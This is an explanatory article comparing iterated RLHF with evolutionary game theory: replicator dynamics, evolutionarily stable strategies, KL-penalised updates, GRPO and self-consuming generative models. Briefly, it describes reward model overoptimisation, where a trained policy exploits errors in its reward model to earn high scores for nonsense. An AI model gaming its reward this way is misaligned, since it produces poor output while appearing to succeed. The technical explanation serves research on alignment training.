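# Iterated RLHF compared with frequency-dependent selection and evolutionarily stable strategies

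## What are iterated RLHF, frequency-dependent selection and an evolutionarily stable strategy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat this procedure over several rounds, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest model's responses.

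Evolutionary biology has a theory of similar processes. Under frequency-dependent selection, the reproductive success of a type of organism depends on how common that type and its rivals are, so a successful type changes its own prospects as it spreads. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that no rare alternative can invade once the whole population has adopted it. Iterated RLHF might therefore be a kind of frequency-dependent selection, and the policies it settles on might be evolutionarily stable. Whether this is right depends on the details of both iterated RLHF and the evolutionary theory.

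### One round of RLHF

In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Before the first round, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers to give it a reasonable starting point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the three steps of each round: collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising the policy.

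In the first step, the policy generates two responses to each of many prompts, and a rater picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to compare responses consistently than to score them on a scale.

The second step turns these choices into a score. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system for chess players:

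$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_0$ to $y_1$. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the probabilities it assigns to the recorded choices are as high as possible. Because each response has only one score, the model cannot represent a cycle in which most raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

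In the third step the reward model stays frozen and the policy learns from it. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The objective, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write it, is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

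The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model before this training began. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is multiplied by $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy is penalized by $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, each time the policy produces it.

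Developers use this penalty because the reward model is only an estimate. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered* that without it, the policy can find responses that the reward model scores too highly, and may end up producing nonsense that earns an excellent score. Overoptimisation is a rise in the reward model's score while quality by the true standard falls.

### Why developers repeat the round

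The KL penalty slows overoptimisation but does not correct the reward model's errors. The reward model learns from comparisons among the starting policy's responses, most of which are mediocre. Training on its scores then moves the policy towards better responses, where the reward model is least reliable because its training data contains few such examples. Its predictions become poorly calibrated, so responses predicted to win 80% of their comparisons no longer win 80% of them. Chaudhari and colleagues give this as the reason for iterating.

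Collecting new comparisons addresses the problem directly. In round $k$, the previous round's policy $\pi_{k-1}$ generates new pairs of responses, raters judge them, developers refit the reward model, and training against it yields $\pi_k$. The refitted reward model has been trained on responses like those $\pi_{k-1}$ produces, but not on the responses the policy will produce after further training, so the same problem can recur with those responses.

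This description leaves several choices open. Wolf and colleagues point out that the reward model can learn from the latest comparisons alone, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of them, and that each round's training can start from the latest policy, the original one, or something between the two. The reference policy can also stay fixed or move up to the previous round's policy, which determines whether the KL penalty ties the policy to its origin or only limits the length of each step. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the name "iterative RLHF" only when comparisons are collected in large batches, rather than with an update after every comparison, because updating a large language model takes a lot of compute.

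Researchers mixed feedback with training before the method was used on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. While the agent acted and learned from a predicted reward, people compared video clips of its behaviour one or two seconds long, and the researchers kept refitting the reward predictor to all the comparisons collected so far. When they instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The labels in this test were synthetic and followed the game's real score, so human error cannot explain the result. The agent's behaviour had changed since the comparisons were collected, so they no longer covered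 what it was doing.

Five years later, Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the idea to language models at the AI company Anthropic, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They updated reward models and policies about once a week and had crowdworkers talk with each new policy, choosing between two responses at each turn. One purpose was to collect more good responses, which had been scarce in the data.

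Gauthier and colleagues write that leading training pipelines have since moved to the iterated form, although not all follow the three steps exactly. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 went through several stages that combined rejection sampling (generating many responses and keeping those that score best) with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The last of these trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model in the training step. Despite these variations, the current policy still determines which responses people compare, and those comparisons shape the next policy.

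### Selection that depends on frequency

Some traits help an organism about equally whatever its neighbours are like, but the benefit of others depends on the neighbours. The standard example is sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces evolutionary game theory to R. A. Fisher, who asked in 1930 why so many species have about as many males as females, even where most males never mate, as among elephant seals. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if a population has three females to every male, the average male leaves three times as many offspring as the average female. Parents who produce sons then have more grandchildren, and a tendency to produce sons spreads. The advantage shrinks as males become more common and disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If males outnumber females, the same process favours daughters.

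The replicator equation puts such processes in general form. Let $p_i$ be the share of type $i$ in a large population, $f_i$ its fitness, and $\bar f = \sum_i p_i f_i$ the average fitness. Then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Types with above-average fitness grow as a share of the population, and those with below-average fitness shrink. Some versions of the equation, including the encyclopedia's, divide the right-hand side by $\bar f$, which changes the speed but not the path as long as average fitness is positive. The equation has no mutation term, so a type that is absent stays absent, however well it would have done.

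When individuals meet at random in pairs, the fitness of type $i$ is $f_i = \sum_j p_j\,u(i,j)$, where $p_j$ is the share of type $j$ and $u(i,j)$ is the payoff to $i$ from meeting $j$. Frequency dependence enters here because the shares now appear in the formula for fitness. A type's growth rate can depend on the mixture even without frequency dependence. If every $f_i is constant, the average fitness $\bar f$ still changes with the mixture, so a type can grow quickly among poor rivals and slowly among good ones. In this ordinary competition for shares, the type with the highest fitness always wins. The ranking of the types can change as the population does only if the $f_i$ vary with the shares.

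### From Nash equilibrium to evolutionary stability

Game theory applies when payoffs depend on what others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. This condition is too weak for biology because it allows deviations that leave the player's payoff unchanged. For example, in one game, two players of strategy S get 2 each when they meet, and players in every other pairing get 1 each. A population in which everyone plays strategy T is in equilibrium, since a lone S-player gets 1 like everybody else. But the S-player is at no disadvantage either, and as soon as two S-players meet, they get more than the rest, so S takes over.

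John Maynard Smith and George Price closed this gap in "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973). Write $u(\sigma,\mu)$ for the payoff to strategy $\sigma$ against strategy $\mu$. Then $\sigma$ is an ESS if, for every other strategy $\mu$, one of two conditions holds:

1. $u(\sigma,\sigma) > u(\mu,\sigma)$, or
2. $u(\sigma,\sigma) = u(\mu,\sigma)$ and $u(\sigma,\mu) > u(\mu,\mu)$.

The reason for this form becomes clear if one lets a small share $\varepsilon$ of mutants playing $\mu$ into a population of residents playing $\sigma$. The residents' advantage over the mutants is

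$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[u(\sigma,\sigma) - u(\mu,\sigma)\big] + \varepsilon\big[u(\sigma,\mu) - u(\mu,\mu)\big]$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, nearly everyone meets residents, so the first bracket determines the outcome unless it is zero, in which case the second bracket, for the rare meetings with mutants, does. In the example above, T ties with S in the first bracket and loses in the second, so T is a Nash equilibrium strategy but not an ESS. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium strategy, but some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS.

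A strategy is evolutionarily stable only relative to a list of alternatives, so it may resist every rival on the list and still be invaded by one that nobody included.

### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Price's own example was a contest between two animals over a resource. Hawks fight until they win or suffer injury. Doves share with other doves and retreat from hawks. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works the case in which the resource is worth 2 and an injury costs 4. Two hawks are equally likely to win or to get hurt, which comes to $(2-4)/2 = -1$ each. The payoffs to the animal in the left-hand column are:

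| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither type can hold the population alone. Among doves a rare hawk earns 2 where the doves earn 1, and among hawks a rare dove earns 0 where the hawks earn −1. If a fraction $p$ of the population are hawks, a hawk earns $2-3p$ on average and a dove $1-p$. The two are equal at $p = 1/2$. Below that share hawks do better and increase; above it they do worse and decline. The replicator equation becomes

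$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(1-2p)$$

and from any starting mixture that contains both types the population moves to one half hawks.

The mixture is also an ESS. Let $\sigma$ be the strategy of playing hawk half the time, and $\mu$ that of playing hawk with some other probability $q$. Every strategy earns exactly 0.5 against $\sigma$, so the first condition fails and $\sigma$ must meet the second. It does, because $u(\sigma,\mu) - u(\mu,\mu)$ equals $2(q - \tfrac12)^2$, which is positive for every $q$ other than one half.

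The average payoff at the stable mixture is 0.5, compared with 1 in a population of only doves. When a fraction $p$ of the population are hawks, the average is $1 - 2p^2$, so once the first hawk appears, selection lowers the average until hawks make up half the population. A stable population can be worse off than an unstable one because neither the replicator equation nor the definition of an ESS takes into account the good of the population as a whole. The same applies to any training process that selection describes, so showing that a policy is evolutionarily stable would not show that it is good.

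An ESS that includes probabilities can describe either an individual or a population. Each animal might play hawk half the time, or half the animals might always play hawk. Biologists call the second case an evolutionarily stable state. A language model's policy can also be read either way, as one player that randomises or as a population of responses with different shares.

### Three kinds of stability

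People who say that a process has "stabilised" may have any of three properties in mind. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. An attracting state is a fixed point to which the process returns after a small disturbance. A state that resists invasion satisfies the conditions for an ESS. Under the replicator equation these come apart:

| State | Fixed point | Attracts nearby states | Resists invasion |
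|---|---|---|---|
| Doves only | yes | no | no |
| Half hawks, half doves | yes | yes | yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors, equal shares | yes | no | no |
| The three-type game described below | yes | yes | no |

A population of doves stays as it is only because no hawk is present. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy earns the same when the shares are equal, so the shares don't change. After a disturbance, they circle that point without getting closer to it. Garrido-Merchán simulated the equation from shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The product of the three shares, which stays constant along an exact orbit, had barely changed after fifty thousand steps. The average payoff is zero throughout, so someone who plotted only that would see a flat line and might conclude that the shares had stopped changing.

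An ESS always attracts nearby states under the replicator equation, but a state can attract nearby states without being an ESS. For example, suppose three types earn payoffs of (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0) against types one, two and three. With equal shares, each type earns 2/3, and the population spirals back to equal shares after a small disturbance. A mutant that always plays the first strategy earns as much against the mixture as the mixture earns against itself. But the mutant earns 0 against itself, while the mixture earns −4/3 against the mutant, so the mixture fails the second condition for an ESS. The two tests give different results because the replicator equation lets the other two types adjust their shares when the first becomes more common, while the invasion test sets the mutant against residents who keep to their proportions.

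### The proposed mapping

The simplest comparison with iterated RLHF treats the possible responses to a prompt as the types. The policy is the population, a response's probability is its share of that population, and its reward is its fitness. Another version treats whole policies as the types, with an incumbent and a challenger. Garrido-Merchán reads the ESS conditions this way, as a test of whether a newly trained policy can establish itself in an existing pool. This version suits training schemes that maintain many policies at once. Ordinary iterated RLHF keeps one at a time, so its challengers would have to be hypothetical.

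Either version is a hypothesis that could fail in more than one way. Training would have to change the probabilities of responses as the replicator equation changes shares, even though nothing in a language model reproduces. Reward would also have to depend on the mixture of responses. It is not clear that it does within a round, because a frozen reward model gives a response the same score however often the policy produces it. Leaving the KL penalty aside, frequency dependence would have to come from refitting the reward model between rounds or from a different definition of reward. Finally, a policy that seems to have stopped changing between rounds may be near a fixed point or may be changing too slowly to notice. A flat reward curve does not show whether the policy would return after a disturbance, or whether a response it almost never produces could displace it.

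## Does RLHF select, when nothing in it reproduces?

For one version of the RLHF update, the match with the replicator equation is exact. Take a single prompt, so that the policy is a list of probabilities $\pi(y)$, and suppose that developers reset the reference policy to the current policy $\pi_t$ before each step. The step then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\big)$$

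The strength of the penalty is written $\eta$ here, to keep it apart from the $\beta$ of a fixed reference policy. The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{r(y)/\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_t(y')\, e^{r(y')/\eta}$$

A response's new probability is its old probability times $e^{r(y)/\eta}$, divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\eta \ln Z - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{t+1})$. The first term is the same for every $\pi$, and the divergence is positive unless $\pi$ equals $\pi_{t+1}$, so $\pi_{t+1}$ maximizes the objective.

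*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the exact update that its training method approximates. The paper's reward is a response's chance of beating a sample from the current policy, but the derivation works for any reward that stays fixed during the step.

When generations do not overlap, a type's share of the next generation is its current share times its average number of offspring, divided by the population's average. If $e^{r(y)/\eta}$ replaces the number of offspring, the two formulas are identical. Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights or Hedge, and use it to choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs become known only afterwards. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule's equivalence to the discrete-time replicator dynamics as well known.

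An RLHF step also matches the replicator differential equation when every reward is constant. The share of a type with reward $r$ after time $t$ is then its starting share times $e^{rt}$, rescaled so that all shares sum to one. One step with penalty $\eta$ therefore has exactly the same effect as running the equation for time $1/\eta$. If the rewards change as the policy changes, the match holds only for small steps, because each step uses the rewards from its starting point. Garrido-Merchán shows how the error can build up by running multiplicative weights for two players of rock-paper-scissors who started near equal shares. Under the continuous equation, they would circle equal shares without moving further away. After two thousand steps of size 0.1, the first player's probability of rock had fallen from 0.40 to 0.14, and the pair's combined KL divergence from equal shares had grown from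 0.04 to 1.2.

### One step in numbers

Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\eta = 1$. Multiplying the shares by $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$ gives about 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives new shares of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The mean reward rises from 0.5 to about 1.06.

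A second step with the same rewards gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. B's reward stayed at 1, but B gained in the first step because the average reward was below 1, and lost in the second because the average had risen above 1. After five steps C has about 98%.

With a fixed reference policy the outcome is different. The same derivation gives the policy that maximises the penalised objective as

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

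With $\beta = 1$ and the starting policy as reference, the policy again reaches 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, but now it stays there however long training continues. Resetting the reference before each of $t$ steps has the same effect as a single optimisation with the penalty weakened to $\beta = \eta/t$.

On the way to this fixed point, the penalty acts like a reduction in fitness. If the policy climbs the penalised objective according to the replicator equation, a response becomes more common when $r(y) - \beta \ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ exceeds the average. This quantity falls as the response becomes more common relative to the reference policy, and growth stops when it is the same for every response. Garrido-Merchán describes a term of the same form, with the uniform distribution as the reference, as a kind of mutation. The term does make rare types more common, but unlike real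 mutation, it cannot create an absent type.

### The objection

A critic could accept all this algebra and still deny that RLHF selects anything. Birds in a population differ in their genes, leave different numbers of offspring, and pass on their traits. A language model in training has only one set of weights, and a response that scores well has no descendants in the next policy. The optimiser uses its score to update the weights, then discards the response. The model also has no separate lineages. Two bird populations on different islands can evolve apart for thousands of generations and compete when they meet again, whereas a model's responses to a prompt all come from the same function at the same time.

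The shared formula is also weak evidence by itself that RLHF selects, because it appears in processes that people don't usually call selection. Bayes' rule has exactly the same form as the update above, although hypotheses don't reproduce. The rule multiplies a hypothesis's old probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the result.

The objection is right that RLHF lacks the mechanisms of biological evolution. Whether this matters depends on which results we borrow, since a theorem about the replicator equation holds for any system that follows the equation. Garrido-Merchán takes this position, dropping the biological metaphor and keeping only the mathematical limit.

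The lack of offspring does no harm to the mathematics, because a single learner can follow the replicator equation. A theorem by Börgers and Sarin from 1997, which Garrido-Merchán restates, concerns someone who chooses repeatedly among several options. After choosing option $i$ and receiving a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1, the learner raises the probability of $i$ by $\alpha u(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers the probability of every other option $j$ by $\alpha u \pi_j$. In any one step all the options except the chosen one lose, including better ones. But averaged over the learner's possible choices, the change in $\pi_i$ is

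$$\alpha\, \pi_i \Big(u_i - \sum_j \pi_j u_j\Big)$$

which is the replicator equation. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the learner's actual path converges to the equation's solution over any fixed span of time. There is no population here, only one learner whose habits change.

The factor $\pi_t(y)$ corresponds to inheritance, since the next policy starts from the current probabilities and past success therefore persists. In iterated RLHF, whether it persists depends on the reference policy. Suppose developers optimise fully in every round. If they also reset the reference to the current policy each time, the policy after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp\big(\sum_k r_k(y)/\eta\big)$, where $r_k$ is the reward model of round $k$, so every earlier reward model still affects the policy. If the reference stays fixed, the policy after round $t$ depends only on the original policy and the latest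 reward model, and earlier policies influence it only through raters' comparisons of their responses. This second procedure resembles repeated selection from the same founding population more than selection over many generations.

### Responses share weights

The lack of separate individuals is a more serious difficulty. The exact update assumes that training can change the probability of each response independently, as if the policy were a table with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. When Hennes and colleagues prove their equivalence they use this assumption explicitly. In a neural network the logits all depend on the same weights $\theta$. If training pushes up the logit of each response $a$ in proportion to its advantage $A(a)$, meaning its reward minus the average, then for small steps the logit of response $b$ changes by

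$$\eta \sum_a K(b,a)\, A(a), \qquad K(b,a) = \nabla_\theta\, y(b) \cdot \nabla_\theta\, y(a)$$

where $y(a)$ is the logit of $a$ and $\eta$ is now the size of the step. The number $K(b,a)$ measures how far a change to the weights that favours $a$ also favours $b$. For a table, $K$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are the same response and 0 otherwise, and the replicator equation follows.

The three responses in the earlier example, A, B and C, have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and advantages of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose that A and C open with the same paragraphs and differ only in their final answers, so that $K(A,C) = 0.8$, while B is unrelated to both. With a step size of 1, the update that favors C now also raises A's logit, and the three logits change by 0.7, 0.5 and 1.1. The new shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. A, the worst response, has gained slightly and B, which is above average, has lost, which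 cannot happen under the replicator equation.

This departs from the replicator equation, but not necessarily from biology. A useless gene variant can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, which biologists call hitchhiking. Models of hitchhiking need more than one number per type. A theory of RLHF as selection would similarly need a table of overlaps between responses, and that table would change as the weights change.

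Shared weights are also why training works. A response of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so a model that learned about each exact text separately would gain almost nothing from training. For the comparison to be useful, the types have to be classes of responses, such as polite refusals or solutions by a certain method. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses classes of this kind, grouping a model's solutions into recurring modes of reasoning. The less that reinforcing one class affects the others, the better the replicator equation describes their shares.

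### Sampling in place of mutation

The exact update covers every possible response, but developers can score only the responses they sample. If the policy produces a particular excellent answer once in a million attempts and the developers draw 64 samples, they have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of seeing it. If they don't see it, its score doesn't affect the update.

Rad and colleagues derive an extreme version of this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker, such as a program's unit tests, replaces the reward model. In their equations, if the policy's probability of producing a correct solution is zero, it stays at zero. Actual language models give every text some probability, however small, so in principle they can reach better responses, but in practice a training run can still settle without trying them.

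Sampling therefore serves some of the same functions as mutation. It produces rare responses to compare, and because the policy composes each response token by token, it can produce combinations that appear nowhere in its training data. But the responses become less varied as training succeeds. A policy that gives one response a probability of 99.9% will rarely produce another to compare it with, whereas organisms keep mutating even after a population has become uniform. Shared weights can partly compensate, since reinforcing a sampled response can also make a similar, unsampled one more likely.

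Developers can also add responses from outside the current policy, which resembles immigration. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that direct preference optimisation uses a fixed pair of responses that need not come from that policy, whereas group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several fresh samples from it. Tsai and colleagues add a stronger model's answer to the candidates for each prompt. Without these answers, the trained model's win rate on a standard test of chat quality ended 6 to 10 percentage points lower. This suggests that outside variation helps, but the evidence comes from single runs, and the model that supplied the answers also judged the test.

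### How ordinary policy gradients differ

Even for a table, the most common form of reinforcement learning does not follow the replicator equation. A softmax policy turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, and the ordinary policy gradient moves the logits in the direction that raises the mean reward fastest. Hennes and colleagues write the two updates side by side. Under the replicator dynamics the logit of response $a$ changes by $\eta A(a)$. Under the softmax policy gradient it changes by

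$$\eta\, \pi(a)\, A(a)$$

The extra factor is the response's own probability. Training reinforces a rare response only when the policy samples it, so the average update toward it is small even if the response is very good.

In the example, the logits would change by −0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 with a step size of 1. C has three times B's advantage but a third of its probability, so they get the same push and C remains a third as common as B. Here are the three updates from the same starting shares:

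| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Replicator update | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Softmax policy gradient | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Replicator update with A and C sharing weights | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The difference matters most when the rewards change. Hennes and colleagues had a learner play matching pennies, in which it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner had a third option that always lost. By the time of the switch, the policy gradient learner had made tails so improbable that it was slow to recover. Its total shortfall compared with always playing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a Hedge learner stayed constant.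 Iterated RLHF has the same kind of switch whenever developers refit the reward model. A response that the old reward model scored too low may be very rare by the time the new one corrects the mistake.

Hennes and colleagues remove the extra factor by changing one line of the algorithm, and they call the result Neural Replicator Dynamics. They tested it with neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and the card game Goofspiel, reversing the rewards at intervals. It converged faster than the ordinary policy gradient in all three games. The corrected method follows the replicator equation exactly only when the policy is stored as a table, because neural networks share weights.

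GRPO, which reinforces samples that score above their group's average, also has an extra factor. Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong solution. With two types, right and wrong, the replicator equation makes $p$ fall at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference in fitness. For GRPO, Rad and colleagues derive a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$ times the difference. Under the replicator equation with a constant difference in fitness, $p$ would fall exponentially fast. Under GRPO with a perfect checker, $p$ eventually falls only as $1/t^2$.

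The two rules also give different results for equally good responses. Suppose two correct solutions start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and every other response is wrong. Under the replicator equation, their ratio never changes, so they end at 0.75 and 0.25. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, the solution that starts ahead grows faster and ends with a probability of 1. The replicator equation therefore predicts that more variety will survive than this analysis does.

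Rad and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs while corrupting the checker's verdicts. As predicted, accuracy rose when right solutions passed more often than wrong ones and fell when they passed less often. It is encouraging that the result held in a real network with shared weights, but almost any account in which training increases rewarded behaviour would predict the same direction. The finer predictions about speed and about which correct solution wins would better test the replicator-like form.

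None of this changes the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. A tabular softmax policy trained to convergence against a frozen reward model and a fixed reference would reach the normalised form of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ by either route. The route matters because developers usually stop training well before convergence.

### When copying is literal

In some training schemes, responses do leave copies. The simplest is the rejection sampling that Meta used for Llama 3, in which developers sample $N$ responses to each prompt and fine-tune the next policy to imitate the highest-scoring one. If the next policy imitates perfectly, it gives each response as often as that response won. With $N = 4$, the probabilities of the three responses in the example would go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. C wins whenever it appears among the four samples, which happens with probability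 $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. A response's share can grow by at most a factor of $N$ in one round, whatever its reward.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a version that happens without anyone planning it. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, users choose one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that can train later models. In their model, $K$ samples compete and a user chooses $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. The next generator learns from the chosen samples only, so that

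$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{1 + \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{\,r(x_j) - r(x)}}\right]$$

The average is over the other $K-1$ samples, $x_2$ to $x_K$, which come from $p_t$. $H(x)$ is the expected number of copies $x$ leaves, relative to its present share. It depends on the competing samples even though the rewards are fixed. As $K$ grows, $H(x)$ approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by the average of $e^{r}$, which is the KL-penalised step with $\eta = 1$. The generator is trained without reward values or a computed penalty, but Ferbach and colleagues conclude that, in this limit, $t$ rounds of choosing and retraining have the same result as one optimisation with $\beta = 1/t$.

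They also prove that the mean of $e^r$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Fisher gave a similar theorem for natural selection in 1930, in which the variance in fitness sets how fast mean fitness increases. The same process eventually eliminates the variance, so the generator ends up producing only the highest-reward samples, in their original relative proportions.

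Their experiments are consistent with this. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals, generating 50,000 images in each round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, almost all the images were of airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever it recognised, a reward designed not to favour any class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data in each round was real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

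Real data in such a loop resembles immigration more than the KL penalty does, because it keeps adding types regardless of their fitness and can restore one that has died out. It also limits how far selection can go. If each round mixes one part reference data with $\lambda$ parts samples chosen from $K$ candidates, and $\lambda$ is less than $1/(K-1)$, the generator's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds $-\ln\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big)$. With two candidates and $\lambda = 1/2$, this is about 0.69. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a small amount of real data did not prevent users who chose maliciously from misdirecting the generator.

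In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), a model's owner and the public select in turn. If some outputs are favourites of both, only those survive, again in their original proportions. If the owner and the public share no favourite, the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them. This second result depends on how the public's choices enter the training data. If both sets of choices multiplied the outputs' shares in every round, then with many candidates the output with the highest total reward would win, and it could be a compromise that is neither side's favourite. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. Rewards then come to depend on the mix of outputs, and an output with a large enough head start takes over.

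Even when the chosen texts are literally copied, the analogy with organisms is incomplete, because developers train one model on all of them together. In effect, every member of the next generation has all the survivors as its parents. The proofs assume that the model reproduces the survivors' frequencies exactly, but a network with shared weights will do so only approximately.

### Which results carry over

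Several results of evolutionary game theory need only the replicator rule, so they hold whether the shares belong to groups of animals or to responses. If each option's reward is constant, the mean reward never falls. The rule eliminates any option that always earns less than a particular alternative, whatever the mixture. An ESS attracts nearby states. In two-player zero-sum games, the time averages of the shares converge to a Nash equilibrium if one exists that gives every option a positive share.

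*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys results about where the replicator dynamics can end up. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, one can draw an arrow from each option to every option that beats it. A sink equilibrium is a set of options that no arrow leaves and in which every option can be reached from every other by following arrows. It may be a single unbeaten option or a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains a sink equilibrium. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every option, almost all paths keep returning close to where they have been. A policy that followed these dynamics in such a game would therefore not settle down.

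These results hold only as far as training follows the rule. Hennes and colleagues show that in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, time averages converge to the equilibrium under the replicator dynamics but not under the softmax policy gradient. The rise in mean reward is more robust, because the ordinary policy gradient directly increases mean reward. With a fixed reward and small enough steps, the mean rises even when responses share weights.

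Other results need an actual population. In a finite population, a worse type can take over by luck, with a probability that depends on the population's size. Alpha-rank, a method that Garrido-Merchán describes, uses these probabilities to rank policies by the share of time a small population would consist entirely of each one. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy gets a third. A developer can apply alpha-rank to saved versions of a model, but the population is then imaginary, and the developer picks its size. Noise in RLHF depends instead on the number of samples and comparisons.

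The invasion test also requires residents and mutants that remain distinct. A single policy has no such division, because raising the probability of any response lowers the combined probability of all the others, so the test can only apply to a hypothetical challenger. Kinship explanations of cooperation carry over least of all, because they depend on which individuals share ancestors, and the responses of a single policy have no ancestry.

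## When does a response's reward depend on what else the policy produces?

When fitness is constant, the same type wins from any starting mixture that contains it, but under frequency-dependent selection the winner can depend on the mixture. To test which case a version of RLHF resembles, we can change the mix of responses the policy produces and check whether a response with the same text gets a different reward, and whether its rank among the other responses changes.

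Biologists would call selection frequency-dependent whenever a response's reward changes with what else the policy produces. This can change which responses selection favours only if it changes how they rank. Otherwise, only the strength of selection varies.

### A fixed reward model

While the reward model stays frozen, neither the reward nor the rank changes, because the model's only inputs are the prompt and one response.

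The KL penalty complicates this slightly, because it grows as a response becomes more common and can push that response's effective reward below that of a rarer one. This frequency dependence is limited, because the penalty depends only on the response's own share, whatever its competitors are, and only keeps the policy near the reference. The cases below omit the penalty except where stated.

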